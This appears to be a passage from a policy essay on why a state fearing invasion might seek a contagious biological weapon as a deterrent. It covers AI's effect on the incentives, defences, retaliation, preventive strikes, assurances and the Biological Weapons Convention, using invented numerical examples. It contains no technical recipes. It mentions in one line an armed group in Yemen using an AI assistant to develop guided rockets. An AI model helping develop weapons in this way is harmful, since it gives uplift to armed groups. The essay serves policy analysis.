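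In December 2025 Israel Hayom's *Iran races to develop chemical weapons before Trump-Netanyahu meeting* relayed an unconfirmed report that Iran had accelerated work on chemical or biological weapons because it feared another war. In July 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed that Iran "definitely" had chemical weapons and said that the attacks had set back its nuclear capability considerably, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran 'definitely' possesses chemical weapons, PM Benjamin Netanyahu tells US media*.

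The accusations grew in November. The Jerusalem Post reported in *Iran may use chemical weapons, Israel warns US, but officials doubt intelligence* that Israeli intelligence officials had told their American counterparts that Iran was rapidly developing the means to put chemical weapons on missiles. Some American officials were not convinced. The doubters saw the claim as part of Netanyahu's effort to restart the bombing, according to *Iran's Araghchi Slams Israel Over Chemical Weapons Claims* (DeCamp, 2026), an article for Antiwar.com, which opposes the war. Trump then said that Iran might be exploring biological weapons too. *Trump Claims Iran Is Developing Biological Weapons* (International Business Times, 2026) noted that he offered no evidence, though experts think Iran may have some biological capability.

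These claims come mostly from Iran's enemies. Most concern chemical weapons, and none suggests that Iran wants a contagious agent. An analyst at an American advocacy group opposed to the Iranian government told The Jerusalem Post (*Iran's chemical, biological weapons programs may pose global threat*) that the programmes go back more than four decades. If so, Iran did not start them to replace its damaged nuclear programme, although it might now value them more.

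Iran has flatly denied the American allegations. In November 2026 its foreign ministry compared them to the "fraudulent script" that preceded the invasion of Iraq. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had already called Iran a staunch advocate of a world free of weapons of mass destruction in June 2025, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran reaffirms stance against weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons* (2025). A government that hoped to deter an attack with such weapons would gain from leaving some doubt about whether it had them. Iran may be telling the truth, or it may think that suspicion is more likely to bring an attack than prevent one.

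Trump's reaction supports the second view. He responded to the possibility of an Iranian biological programme by saying the United States would "wipe them out" (Benari, 2026, *Trump*). Israeli media have tried to link Iran's pharmaceutical industry to chemical weapons, and Araghchi accused Israel of endangering Iranian patients. Sudan's al-Shifa plant, also a pharmaceutical factory, was bombed on suspicion alone.

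Some Israeli sources expect Iran to avoid these weapons for fear of a more dangerous Israeli response. The Jerusalem Post also suggests that Iran might do more damage to Israel by firing 500 ordinary missiles at once than by adding chemical or biological weapons to its arsenal. That comparison assumes an enemy within missile range, and it would be less clear for a state trying to deter the United States. But Iran's behaviour so far gives little support to the idea that a state without nuclear weapons turns to biological ones, since it has displayed and bargained with its missiles and the Strait of Hormuz.

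### What AI would change

AI could affect this choice in several ways, and they do not all make a contagious weapon more attractive.

A lower price changes a weak state's choice, but perhaps less than one might expect. In the earlier worked example, the defender would lose 50 in an invasion and could expect to lose about 49 from accidental releases over ten years. Suppose the programme itself costs 10 in the same units, and AI cuts this to 1. At a price of 10, the weapon is a bad purchase even if it is certain to prevent the invasion, because 49 + 10 is more than 50. At a price of 1, it is worth having only if it is almost certain to work.

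For the dictator who counts an invasion as a loss of 900, the price matters even less. If deterrence fails, he expects to lose 920, because an attack also carries a 2% chance of a release that he counts as a loss of 1,000. If the weapon has a chance *q* of deterring the attack, he would want it at the higher price when 49 + 10 + (1 − *q*) × 920 is less than 900, which requires *q* above about 8.6%. At the lower price, *q* must be above about 7.6%. His decision depends mainly on how much he fears the invasion and the disease. Cheaper development matters most to a government that already wants the weapon but has lacked the skill or time to make it. It is still uncertain how much AI now helps such a government in the laboratory, because the clearest evidence of uplift comes from written tests.

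Easier concealment would protect a programme until the weapon is ready, but it would also leave less outside evidence to support a threat when the state makes one. Concealment is more useful to governments planning assassinations or a surprise attack, including the dissatisfied states that worry Koblentz. If AI mainly makes programmes easier to hide, it should make biological weapons more attractive for those purposes than for deterrence.

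AI might also help scientists detect outbreaks and develop treatments faster, which would weaken the threat. In the worked example, the attacker would lose 1,000 from a release, and a risk above 1% was enough to deter it. If better defences cut that loss to 200, the risk would have to exceed 5%. A rich adversary could probably protect its people sooner than a weak state could, so the weapon might do more harm to its owner than to its target, and the adversary would know this.

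The most worrying possibility is that AI could make biological agents more predictable. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes language models, which could help more people use existing knowledge, from specialised biological design tools, which could extend what experts can do. He notes that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. He suggests that Iraq held back partly because it was unsure its weapons would work. If AI let a state predict an agent's effects and confine them to a chosen place or population, both objections would weaken and states might want biological weapons more.

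Sandbrink's argument about motives is sound, though he called the risks he described largely speculative. A weapon that a state could aim and contain would avoid much of the self-harm that makes a contagious threat hard to believe, but it would no longer be an uncontrollable deterrent. His argument implies that the lack of control has put states off such weapons and that they would return to them if they gained it, so it supports a different worry from the one examined here.

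Emma Curran and Nir Eyal reach a compatible conclusion in an essay in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024). They argue that pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential are too transmissible and too hard to control to be useful for attack or deterrence. That is a reasonable judgement for a state that expects to survive, though it may be too strong for a leader who expects to die anyway. If both arguments are right, AI would increase demand for biological weapons mainly by making them less likely to spread out of control.

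A government could also overestimate its control over a weapon. No state could check a computer's forecast of how a disease would spread among people without releasing the disease. A leader might therefore acquire a weapon because an AI model had predicted that its effects would stay within limits, and discover the mistake only after using it. This false confidence is probably more dangerous than low cost, because it removes the main reason for restraint while the danger remains.

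AI is also improving the alternatives to contagious weapons. The group in Yemen used Claude to develop guided rockets, which can be aimed. Software is a large part of the difficulty in building them. If AI makes drones and missiles better and cheaper at least as quickly as it makes biological weapons easier to develop, a weak state could have less reason to consider a contagious weapon than it has today. A state whose enemy is out of range of drones and missiles could have more reason to consider one.

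### Strategy, suspicion and fear of falling behind

The analysis so far assumes that a government chooses a weapon by comparing prices and qualities. Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, thinks that looking mainly at technology misses why a state wants a weapon in the first place. In his essay in the organization's collection, he argues that states want biological weapons because they serve some larger goal, such as security, prestige, the survival of the regime, the autonomy of a government agency or even success in an election. If the goal changes, the desire for the weapon should change too.

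Paxton borrows from Vipin Narang's work on how states have pursued nuclear weapons. Narang describes states that race openly for the bomb, hide their work, work under a patron's protection, or hedge by preparing the option without deciding whether to use it. In Narang's account, a state's strategy determines its technology. Paxton thinks hiding and hedging are the most relevant to biology, but he knows of no evidence that any state has deliberately hedged with biological weapons in Narang's sense.

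If Paxton is right, cheaper technology will not by itself make a contented state want a biological weapon. This fits the historical record, since great advances in biology did not lead to more weapons programmes. AI could still make hedging easier, because a government could keep good civilian laboratories and postpone any decision until it felt threatened. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from ordinary medical work. Paxton gives the example of the toxin in Botox, which the United States produces in large quantities, mainly for cosmetic and medical use, while the same production in Iran would probably make Americans suspicious.

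Paxton's September 2026 article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes how AI could change the goal itself. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act more on their interpretation of ambiguous signals than on facts, and generally assume the worst about a rival. Suspicion in one area then spreads to others. American politicians and technology executives have called for the United States to keep its lead in AI and deny the gains to China, while also warning that AI might end humanity. Paxton thinks this combination could make Chinese leaders feel threatened, whatever assurances Washington gives, and that steps in biology that each side considers defensive could then lead to an arms race.

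Paxton's article concerns two great powers and doesn't show that this has begun. The mechanism could affect a weak state at least as strongly, because such a state has less intelligence of its own to correct a mistaken fear. The Allies once acted on such a fear when they armed themselves against a German biological offensive that Hitler had forbidden.

Talk about how easy the weapons have become to make can have a similar effect. In her essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley quotes a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote of biological weapons that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to produce. Al-Qaeda was a terrorist group, not a government, and it did not succeed, but a minister with little scientific training might also learn about AI's supposed power from the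 people most alarmed by it. Warnings about AI and biology may be justified and still make the weapons sound more useful than they are.

### Why many holders are worse than one

Suppose that, for whatever reason, several states do acquire contagious weapons. Each might judge its own risk of an accident acceptable, but the risks add up. With invented numbers, suppose that each holder has a 0.5% chance of releasing its weapon in any year, by accident or on purpose, independently of the others. The chance of at least one release is

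1 − 0.995^(number of holders × number of years).

| Holders | Chance of at least one release in 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10% |
| 5 | about 39% |
| 10 | about 63% |

Ten holders would pose about the same total risk as one only if each had a yearly chance of a release of about 0.05%, a tenth of the single holder's. States that join later seem more likely to have a higher chance instead, because their teams may be small, rely heavily on AI and have less experience of handling dangerous organisms. If each of the ten had a yearly chance of 1%, the chance of at least one release in twenty years would be about 87%.

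In practice, the risks from different holders would be linked. A crisis between two holders would raise the danger from both, and laboratories that relied on the same AI model might make the same mistake. More holders would also make it harder to know who was responsible for an outbreak. A state that had never released anything could suffer retaliation for a rival's accident, and a threat would be less effective if the adversary could not tell whose weapon it was.

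Self-harm also becomes a weaker reason for restraint as more states acquire the weapon. If a pandemic would do a state the same damage whoever released it, the state should consider how much its own weapon adds to the total risk. The first state to acquire the weapon raises the chance of a release within twenty years from zero to about 10%, while the tenth raises it only from about 59% to 63%.

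## How defence, retaliation and assurances change the incentive

Other governments can try to change what a weak state expects to gain from a contagious weapon. They can reduce the harm it would do, threaten to punish its use, attack the programme before the weapon is ready, or ease the fear that made the weapon attractive. These policies can work against one another. For example, a government that bombs suspect laboratories will find it harder to convince anyone that it has no plans to invade.

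### Making an epidemic less harmful

A state that threatens to start an epidemic relies on deterrence by punishment, and its adversary can weaken that threat by reducing the harm an epidemic would do. Monitoring finds an outbreak sooner, masks and clean indoor air slow it, and vaccines and treatments prevent deaths. Vaccines and treatments take longer to arrive, so they depend on the quicker measures to limit the spread until then. In a hypothetical outbreak where cases double every week, they grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days. If masks and filtered air slow the doubling to every two weeks, cases grow about 140-fold, and a vaccine that arrives on day 100 can still protect most people.

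Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent plan in the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience*. They argue that an adversary will see less point in a biological attack if the target can limit the damage and recover quickly. They present this as an alternative to deterrence by denial, but in Snyder's sense it is a form of denial.

Much of the plan is about preparing before anyone knows which disease is coming. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a national monitoring system that tests wastewater and can detect unknown organisms, and a trust fund that releases emergency money automatically. Biotechnology companies would commit capacity in advance, much as American airlines commit aircraft to a military reserve. Hospitals would keep clinical trial contracts ready, and the government would pay for protective equipment and for prototype vaccines against the most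 worrying families of viruses. The plan also covers drug supplies, because China provided about 40% of American imports of critical pharmaceutical inputs in 2024.

A weak state would judge American defences by their actual condition, which has worsened in some respects. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that in 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, most of it from grants for laboratories and disease monitoring. A court ordered the government to restore the grants in 23 states and the District of Columbia while a lawsuit continues. The United States also lost an important source of information about outbreaks abroad when it left the World Health Organization.

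*AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to 'fight through' it* (Tucker, 2026) describes a US Army strategy for fighting and winning in a "bio-contested environment" by 2035. An army that can keep fighting during an outbreak has one less reason to stay out of a country, although protecting soldiers would not remove a threat aimed at civilians.

The US National Defense University helped produce *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* and presented it in March 2026 with DTRA, the Pentagon's threat reduction agency. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026) sets out the framework's reasoning; DiEuliis also co-wrote the framework. DiEuliis and Giordano consider denial necessary but too reactive, because even good countermeasures take time to reach people. They would add disruption, which means interfering with a programme through intelligence operations,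 sanctions or cyberattacks, and diminishment, which means steadily reducing a country's ability to run such a programme. They warn that these measures could push the work further into hiding. A hidden programme is a poor deterrent, but it can still cause an accident or supply a surprise attack.

Defence can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. Giordano (2025), in *Bold New Bioweapons*, recommends demonstrating defensive and retaliatory capabilities and stating openly what would follow an attack. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this is dangerous when the defences are weak. She argues in an essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that COVID-19 exposed slow detection, confused official advice and public distrust, which no defence ministry can fix by itself. During the bird flu outbreak in American cattle, officials said that industry could make 125 million doses of vaccine within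 130 days. At two doses each, that would have covered less than a fifth of the population.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also fears that other countries will mistake military biodefence for weapons work. She wants civilian agencies to run biodefence and officials to emphasise how hard biological weapons are to make. Her objection is a strong reason not to boast about defences but a weak reason not to build them, and she herself supports better public health. If AI made the laboratory work much easier, her message would no longer be true, and officials could not keep repeating it for long.

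### Who remains exposed

How much defence weakens the threat depends on who has it.

| Who has good protection? | Harm to the adversary | Harm to the weak state | Effect on the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Severe | Severe | Frightening but hard to believe |
| Only the adversary | Small | Severe | Weak |
| Only the weak state | Severe | Small | Frightening and easier to believe |
| Both | Small | Small | Easier to believe but much less frightening |

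Emma Curran and Nir Eyal worry about the case in which only the state with the weapon has protection. In their essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, they imagine a vaccine that saves 97% of a country's people. A release could still kill the other 3%, which should deter almost any government, but perhaps not one facing genocide. They note the "odd upshot" that a better vaccine gives its owner less reason to hold back the disease. This is a good argument for sharing vaccines widely, since a weak state gains little from protection that its adversary also has.

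Poorer countries that have no part in the quarrel could remain exposed whatever the two sides do. In the earlier example, where the attacker stood to gain 10, defences that cut its loss from a release to 200 raised the risk of release needed to deter it to 5%. Suppose poorer countries would still lose 5,000 between them. If the attacker cares nothing about them, the figure stays at 5%. If it gives their losses a tenth of the weight it gives its own, the loss it considers rises to 200 + 500 = 700, and a risk of about 1.4% is enough to deter it.

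Resilience in rich countries alone can turn poorer ones into hostages. If the attacker cares about the poorer countries, their potential losses account for most of the threat's deterrent effect. If it does not, an attack becomes more likely and those countries suffer most of the epidemic. Better protection for them would help in both cases. If their losses fell to 1,000, an attacker that gave those losses a tenth of their full weight would be deterred only by a risk of about 3.3% or more, and far fewer people would die if deterrence failed.

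Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose regional centres, financed by development banks, that would make and stockpile medical supplies. The factories would need ordinary customers between emergencies to stay open. The proposal is sensible, but it has to compete for money with defences at home. The best selfish argument for it is that a rich country cannot insulate itself completely. They cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that COVID-19 cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024.

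### Threats of retaliation

The United States, Britain, France and Russia all reserve the right to use nuclear weapons to deter some non-nuclear attacks. Siegmann (2024), in *Deterrence without destruction*, gives the example of Britain, which promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but, in its 2021 defence review, allows an exception if chemical or biological capabilities make nuclear use necessary.

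Siegmann, writing for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, opposes answering biological threats with nuclear ones. Retaliation requires identifying the attacker, which is much harder with a disease than with a missile. Extending nuclear threats to biology could also weaken the taboo on using nuclear weapons while Western governments are objecting to Russian nuclear blackmail. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) suggests that the taboo may already be under strain. Siegmann would instead rely on early detection, preparedness and open discussion of suspicions.

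The point about identification is weaker for a state that has openly threatened to start an epidemic, but the point about the taboo still holds. Threats of retaliation also fail to deter a government with nothing left to lose. A ruler who expects an invading army to kill him has little more to lose from a nuclear strike. The American warnings to Iraq in 1991 could work partly because the coalition was fighting to free Kuwait and not to overthrow Saddam Hussein. A state that threatens to punish the use of a contagious weapon therefore also needs to limit its war aims, and it cannot honestly promise to do so if it intends to overthrow the other side's government.

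Retaliation is even less useful for deterring possession. Nobody would believe a threat of a nuclear strike over the discovery of a laboratory, and such threats may give a frightened state another reason to want a deterrent. The usual responses are denunciation, sanctions and referral to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action to protect itself or an ally. Amanda Moodie Muldowney writes in her essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that most countries have never said how they would respond to a violation of the ban on biological weapons. A government considering a programme therefore has to guess the penalty from how other violators were treated.

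Moodie Muldowney also suggests prosecuting individuals. Germany, France and Sweden have brought cases against members of the former Syrian government over chemical attacks. Prosecution might not worry a dictator who expects to die in office, but it might worry the scientists and officers he needs, who may expect to outlive him.

### Present violations and future scenarios

Governments have done little to punish recent uses of chemical weapons. In another essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane recall that an international body investigating attacks in Syria lost its mandate when Russia voted against renewing it. At least 27 countries expelled Russian diplomats after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, but Russia denied responsibility and nobody had faced trial by the time of the essay.

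Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, think that speculation draws attention away from such cases. They complain that hypothetical AI-enabled biological weapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses chloropicrin, a chemical weapon from the First World War, against Ukraine. They see a repeat of the years after the September 2001 attacks, when people from other fields promoted untested scenarios and drowned out specialists. Meanwhile, the United States has lost much of what connected technical experts with policymakers. Congress ended an annual report on countering proliferation in 2013, the Pentagon closed an advisory committee in 2019, and a series of specialist conferences stopped after 2023. Arnold and Mauroni do not expect the government to pay for new offices, so they want clearer collaboration with companies and researchers and more use of data on current threats.

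Mauroni (2026) is harsher in *USANCA’s Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense*, accusing some officials of exaggerating biological threats to establish their own importance and some think tanks of doing so to win funding.

Arnold and Mauroni's criticism applies to the idea of an uncontrollable deterrent, since no state is known to have relied on a contagious weapon as a deterrent. But that long record is less reassuring when the technology is changing quickly and defences take years to build. Specialists can also miss things, as American intelligence did with the Soviet programme. Many of the preparations, such as disease monitoring, masks and faster vaccines, are useful anyway because they work against natural outbreaks.

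However, experts and political attention are limited, and on this point Arnold and Mauroni have the stronger argument. If a weak state estimates the penalty it would face from what happened to others, punishing chemical attacks now is one of the more practical ways to discourage biological programmes later.

### Preventive strikes

A government that doubts it can deter the use of a weapon may try to destroy the weapon first. The American missile attack on the al-Shifa plant in Sudan in August 1998 shows how easily this can go wrong. It came less than two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The case against the plant relied heavily on a soil sample that the CIA said contained an ingredient of nerve gas. American officials did not know who owned the plant. In 1999 the United States released the owner's frozen assets instead of defending the freeze in court.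 It has never published convincing evidence that the plant made weapons.

The failure over Iraq was much larger. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection that much of the false case for invading in 2003 came from a defector code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological weapons laboratories. Some intelligence officials had doubted him before the war.

Even fairly good intelligence can produce many such mistakes when real programmes are rare. Suppose that 5% of suspicious laboratories belong to a weapons programme. Analysts correctly flag 80% of those, but also flag 10% of the innocent ones. The share of flagged laboratories that belong to a real programme is

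(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135, or about 30%.

Seven strikes in ten would then hit an innocent target. Halving the false alarms would raise the share of correct strikes only to about 46%. These numbers are invented. The problem is worse for biology than for nuclear weapons because many ordinary laboratories and drug factories look suspicious. A strike on a real weapon could also release the disease.

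Supporters of preventive strikes can reply that waiting is also dangerous and that a strike may buy years. Fear of being bombed might also persuade a government not to start a weapons programme. But an attack may instead convince governments that they need a weapon. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret nuclear programme, though historians disagree about how much the attack caused this. After the 2025 attacks on Iran, Ali Shamkhani said he would now support building a bomb, which suggests a similar reaction.

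So far, states that react this way have mostly favoured nuclear weapons and missiles over biological weapons. A strike campaign could shift the balance towards biological weapons, because nuclear plants are easier to find and bomb than small laboratories. The lesson a government draws probably depends on whether it thinks restraint would keep it safe. If it expects an attack whatever it does, the threat of a strike gives it no reason to hold back.

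### Reducing the wish for a deterrent

Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, observes that states have often given up weapons they no longer needed but "almost never" weapons they still valued. Williams is writing about new technologies that might replace nuclear weapons, but a safer political situation can also make a weapon unnecessary. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs around 1990, as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops were leaving Angola. Participants in a 2023 Nuclear Threat Initiative workshop thought that external threats and the survival of governments had also influenced decisions to acquire or give up biological weapons.

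Most of the proposals in the organisation's collection try to make the weapons less useful or riskier to have. Yassif and her colleagues want governments to be more open about their biological research, better able to trace an outbreak to its source, and more willing to punish violators. Tracing mainly discourages covert attacks. Openness could do more, because it might correct a mistaken belief that a rival has biological weapons. But none of these measures makes an invasion less likely, and Paxton's work on motives suggests that a government that still fears invasion will keep looking for protection.

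In her essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Michelle Bentley wants governments to strengthen the taboo against biological warfare by presenting it as wrong in itself, not merely unwise. This could discourage governments that care about their reputation, but it may do little to stop a desperate one, because the disgust Bentley wants to reinforce would also help make the threat frightening.

Curran and Eyal propose the cheaper step of telling every government that a highly contagious weapon would endanger its own people and leaders. They want each government to know that the others understand this too, so that nobody expects such a weapon to deter. Castro's reported change of mind about nuclear strikes suggests that information can sometimes persuade leaders, but it won't persuade one who expects to die anyway.

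For such a leader, the most direct remedy is a believable promise that nobody will attack. The dictator in the earlier worked example counts an invasion as a loss of 900. Suppose the weapon costs nothing to make, has an even chance of deterring an attack, and brings the same expected loss of 49 from accidents over ten years. If the chance of an attack is *a*, he expects to lose 900*a* without the weapon and 49 + (0.5 × 920*a*) with it, so he wants the weapon if *a* is above about 11%. An assurance that cuts his estimate of that chance from 80% to 40% would not change his decision, but one that cuts it to 10% would. The promise therefore has to be very convincing, and it has to cover the ruler's survival as well as the country's borders.

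Rulers have good reasons to doubt assurances. Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the bargain had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The United States withdrew in 2018 from the nuclear agreement it had made with Iran in 2015. Iran was later attacked twice, and North Korea reportedly believes that diplomacy was still under way both times.

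Some assurances have lasted longer. In 1962 John F. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, and no American invasion followed during the Cold War. Cuba had a powerful patron, and the United States had its own reasons to avoid another crisis. States are probably more likely to keep promises when breaking them would have serious consequences for them. A weak state might trust a guarantee from several countries, or an ally's troops on its soil, more than a signed promise alone. In Poor Toulabi's data, states with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to start biological programmes, though the finding is fragile.

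Relief from isolation is easier to deliver in stages, which lets each side stop if the other cheats. Moodie Muldowney cites research showing that sanctions work better when the target knows exactly what it must do to get them lifted. Participants in the 2023 workshop also suggested that countries pay a share of their national income into a common fund to encourage compliance. The fund could also support an assurance if a stronger state would lose its deposit by attacking, but a great power seems very unlikely to agree to this.

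Paying a government to abandon a weapon may lead others to start programmes so that they can be paid to give them up. Offering trade, medical help and diplomatic contact before anyone starts a programme avoids some of this risk. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also point to the American programmes that gave former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work. Such jobs don't protect a state from invasion, but they reduce the pressure that ambitious scientists have often put on governments to develop weapons.

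An assurance that covers a ruler's survival can also harm that ruler's own people. Foreign governments would be promising not to overthrow someone who may be imprisoning or killing citizens, and might later face strong pressure to intervene. In Libya, the NATO campaign began with a UN mandate to protect civilians from Gaddafi's forces. A promise with an exception for mass killing would be easier to defend morally, but the rulers most likely to want a weapon of last resort are also most likely to fear that exception.

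## What treaties and supply controls can do

Assurances and better defences are meant to make a weak state want a contagious weapon less. Governments can also outlaw the weapon, restrict the supplies and knowledge needed to make it, or decline to invent it. The United States had already developed biological weapons when President Richard Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969, without requiring any other country to do the same. One argument for the decision was that a nuclear power only harms itself by introducing a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

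### Why a nuclear power would give up a cheap weapon

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, arrived at this argument in 1963 while working as a summer consultant to the US arms control agency. In Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls touring Fort Detrick, the centre of the American programme, where a colonel told him that anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson thought this was a reason to stop, because the United States benefited from strategic weapons being too expensive for almost anyone else and so should not want to bring "a super cheap strategic weapon" into the world.

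In *CB weapons*, an essay from about 1969, Meselson called lethal germs "vastly inferior" to nuclear weapons as strategic deterrents. He argued that nuclear powers therefore had no need of germ weapons, and that their overriding interest was to keep other countries from getting them. In *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (2001), he added that the American programme had been pioneering a technology that was hard to create but relatively easy to copy.

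The reasoning can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose a biological weapon is worth *g* to a nuclear power. By developing it, the power makes each of *n* other states more likely to acquire one, by a probability *p*, and each new owner costs it *L*. It loses overall if

*n* × *p* × *L* > *g*.

With invented values of *g* = 1, *n* = 20 and *L* = 100, the nuclear power loses if *p* is above 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. This result depends on *g* being small. It is small for a country that already has a nuclear deterrent, but may not be for a weak state without one.

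The declassified record suggests that other arguments mattered more inside the government. In an October 1969 summary of the options, the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, described biological weapons as relatively inexpensive but also relatively uncontrollable and unreliable, with "no clearly defined military utility". Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping a full capability, because they considered the political consequences unacceptable and the military value doubtful. The staff knew of no country that considered biological weapons important to its security, and they did not argue that other countries would copy American work.

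Meselson may also have had influence through his friend Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for whom he wrote papers. The evidence for this is largely Meselson's own recollection, more than fifty years later. By his account, one of those papers helped persuade Nixon to renounce toxins as well, and the only part that mattered to the president was a passage about Nixon's own credibility.

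Jonathan Tucker, a specialist on biological weapons, took the fear of copying more seriously in *Biological warfare*, his review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's book on the American programme. Tucker rejected Nixon's public reasons for giving up the weapons. Field trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably, and none in the arsenal was contagious, so they could not have caused the global epidemics Nixon warned of. Tucker found it more plausible that planners feared hostile poor countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb". On this view, Nixon was trying to mislead those countries into thinking the weapons were not worth the effort. Tucker also suspected that Nixon wanted to deflect criticism of American herbicide use in Vietnam. If Tucker is right, Nixon's warning applied better to contagious weapons, which the United States did not have, than to the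 weapons it was giving up.

The Soviet Union did not follow the American example. Former officials of the Soviet programme, cited by Meselson, said the Soviet Union believed the renunciation was a hoax to hide a secret American programme. Regis called Nixon's decision naive for this reason. Tucker replied that many more states would probably have pursued the weapons if the United States had not made them less respectable. Nobody can test that claim, but the small number of known programmes is consistent with it.

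### Whether the argument applies to AI and biology

AI strengthens one part of Meselson's argument and weakens another. It could make copying easier, which would raise *p* in the inequality. People who could not have done difficult research themselves may get some of the knowledge from a model trained on its results. But governments now fund AI and biology for medicines, economic growth and protection against disease, so *g* is no longer close to zero. If *g* were 1,000 in the same example, the research would be a net loss only if *p* were above 50%.

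The argument therefore supports giving up particular projects rather than whole fields. It is strongest where the result would be dangerous and have little peaceful value. Scientists give these reasons for a moratorium on mirror bacteria. The argument is much weaker for a general AI model that millions of people use for other purposes, though a developer may be able to keep a dangerous ability out of a useful model.

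Nixon's decision was also easier to carry out because his own government owned the programme he was ending, whereas companies and universities in several countries now do much of the relevant work. A government that stopped alone might fear that a rival would continue, as the Soviet Union did after Nixon's decision.

In 2001, Meselson expected the future of biological weapons to depend less on cults or "even minor states" than on what the major powers did. This is persuasive about supply, because a weak state is more likely to copy a technology than to pioneer it. It is less persuasive about demand, because a government that fears invasion may want a deterrent even if the major powers restrain their own weapons research.

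### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

Nixon's decision helped lead to the BWC, which Britain had proposed. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Meselson points out that the wording covers a government's hostile purposes towards its own citizens as well as other states.

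The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents by their purpose, not by a list of organisms, so new technology does not create a gap in the ban. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) applies this test and concludes that the treaty covers AI-designed pathogens when someone develops them for hostile purposes. A contagious deterrent is therefore already illegal for every member, however the state made it and even if the state never meant to use it. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* puts the membership at 190 states after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025.

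A member of the BWC can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The threat of a conventional invasion would fit that clause poorly, but each member judges for itself whether it applies. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Announcing withdrawal from the BWC in a crisis could serve as a deterrent signal, but it would also give the adversary a reason to attack before the three months were up.

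Meselson told Statecraft that it was very hard to say whether more countries would have biological weapons without the treaty, but that the "rate-limiting step" is a government's decision to have them. A ban may affect that decision by giving officials who oppose a programme a strong argument and by making scientists less willing to join. These effects are real but hard to measure, and they are probably weakest in a dictatorship that expects to be attacked.

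### Why there are no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors or organisation to employ them, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does. Its members declare their weapons and certain factories, which inspectors then visit. Any member can also request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site. Inspectors made nearly 700 visits to declared sites in roughly the first three years of inspections.

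Biological work is harder to inspect because the same organisms and equipment can serve medicine or weapons, and because a state does not need to keep a large stock. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union built a plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, so that it could start producing anthrax weapons at short notice. According to the plant's former deputy director, it carried out test runs but never produced a stockpile, so inspectors looking for finished weapons would have found none.

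Exceptions for defensive research also make bans on biological weapons harder to verify. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) limited US biological work to defence but allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where this was necessary to decide what defences the country needed. The exception is reasonable, since a country can't prepare for a threat it doesn't understand. But an inspector who found such work would have to judge the government's intentions, and another government could falsely give the same explanation.

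In the 1990s members began negotiating a protocol to add verification to the treaty. By 2000, Meselson reports, they generally agreed on an international organisation, declarations of certain laboratories and factories, and investigations when one member suspected another. They disagreed about whether inspectors should also visit declared sites at random.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. The National Security Archive links the decision to concern about confidential business information and about research the government considered defensive. That September, journalists from The New York Times revealed some of the secret American biodefence work, which made other countries more suspicious of the refusal.

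Meselson puts much of the blame on the American pharmaceutical trade association, which he says opposed visits without consulting the companies' leaders. Roy Vagelos, who had run the drug maker Merck, told him after the collapse, "We would welcome verification!" Vagelos explained that drug factories held few secrets, but he would not have let inspectors into research laboratories. This is one executive's view, and Meselson is recalling it many years later. Excluding research laboratories would also weaken the plan, because a small weapons programme seems at least as likely to be in one of them as in a factory.

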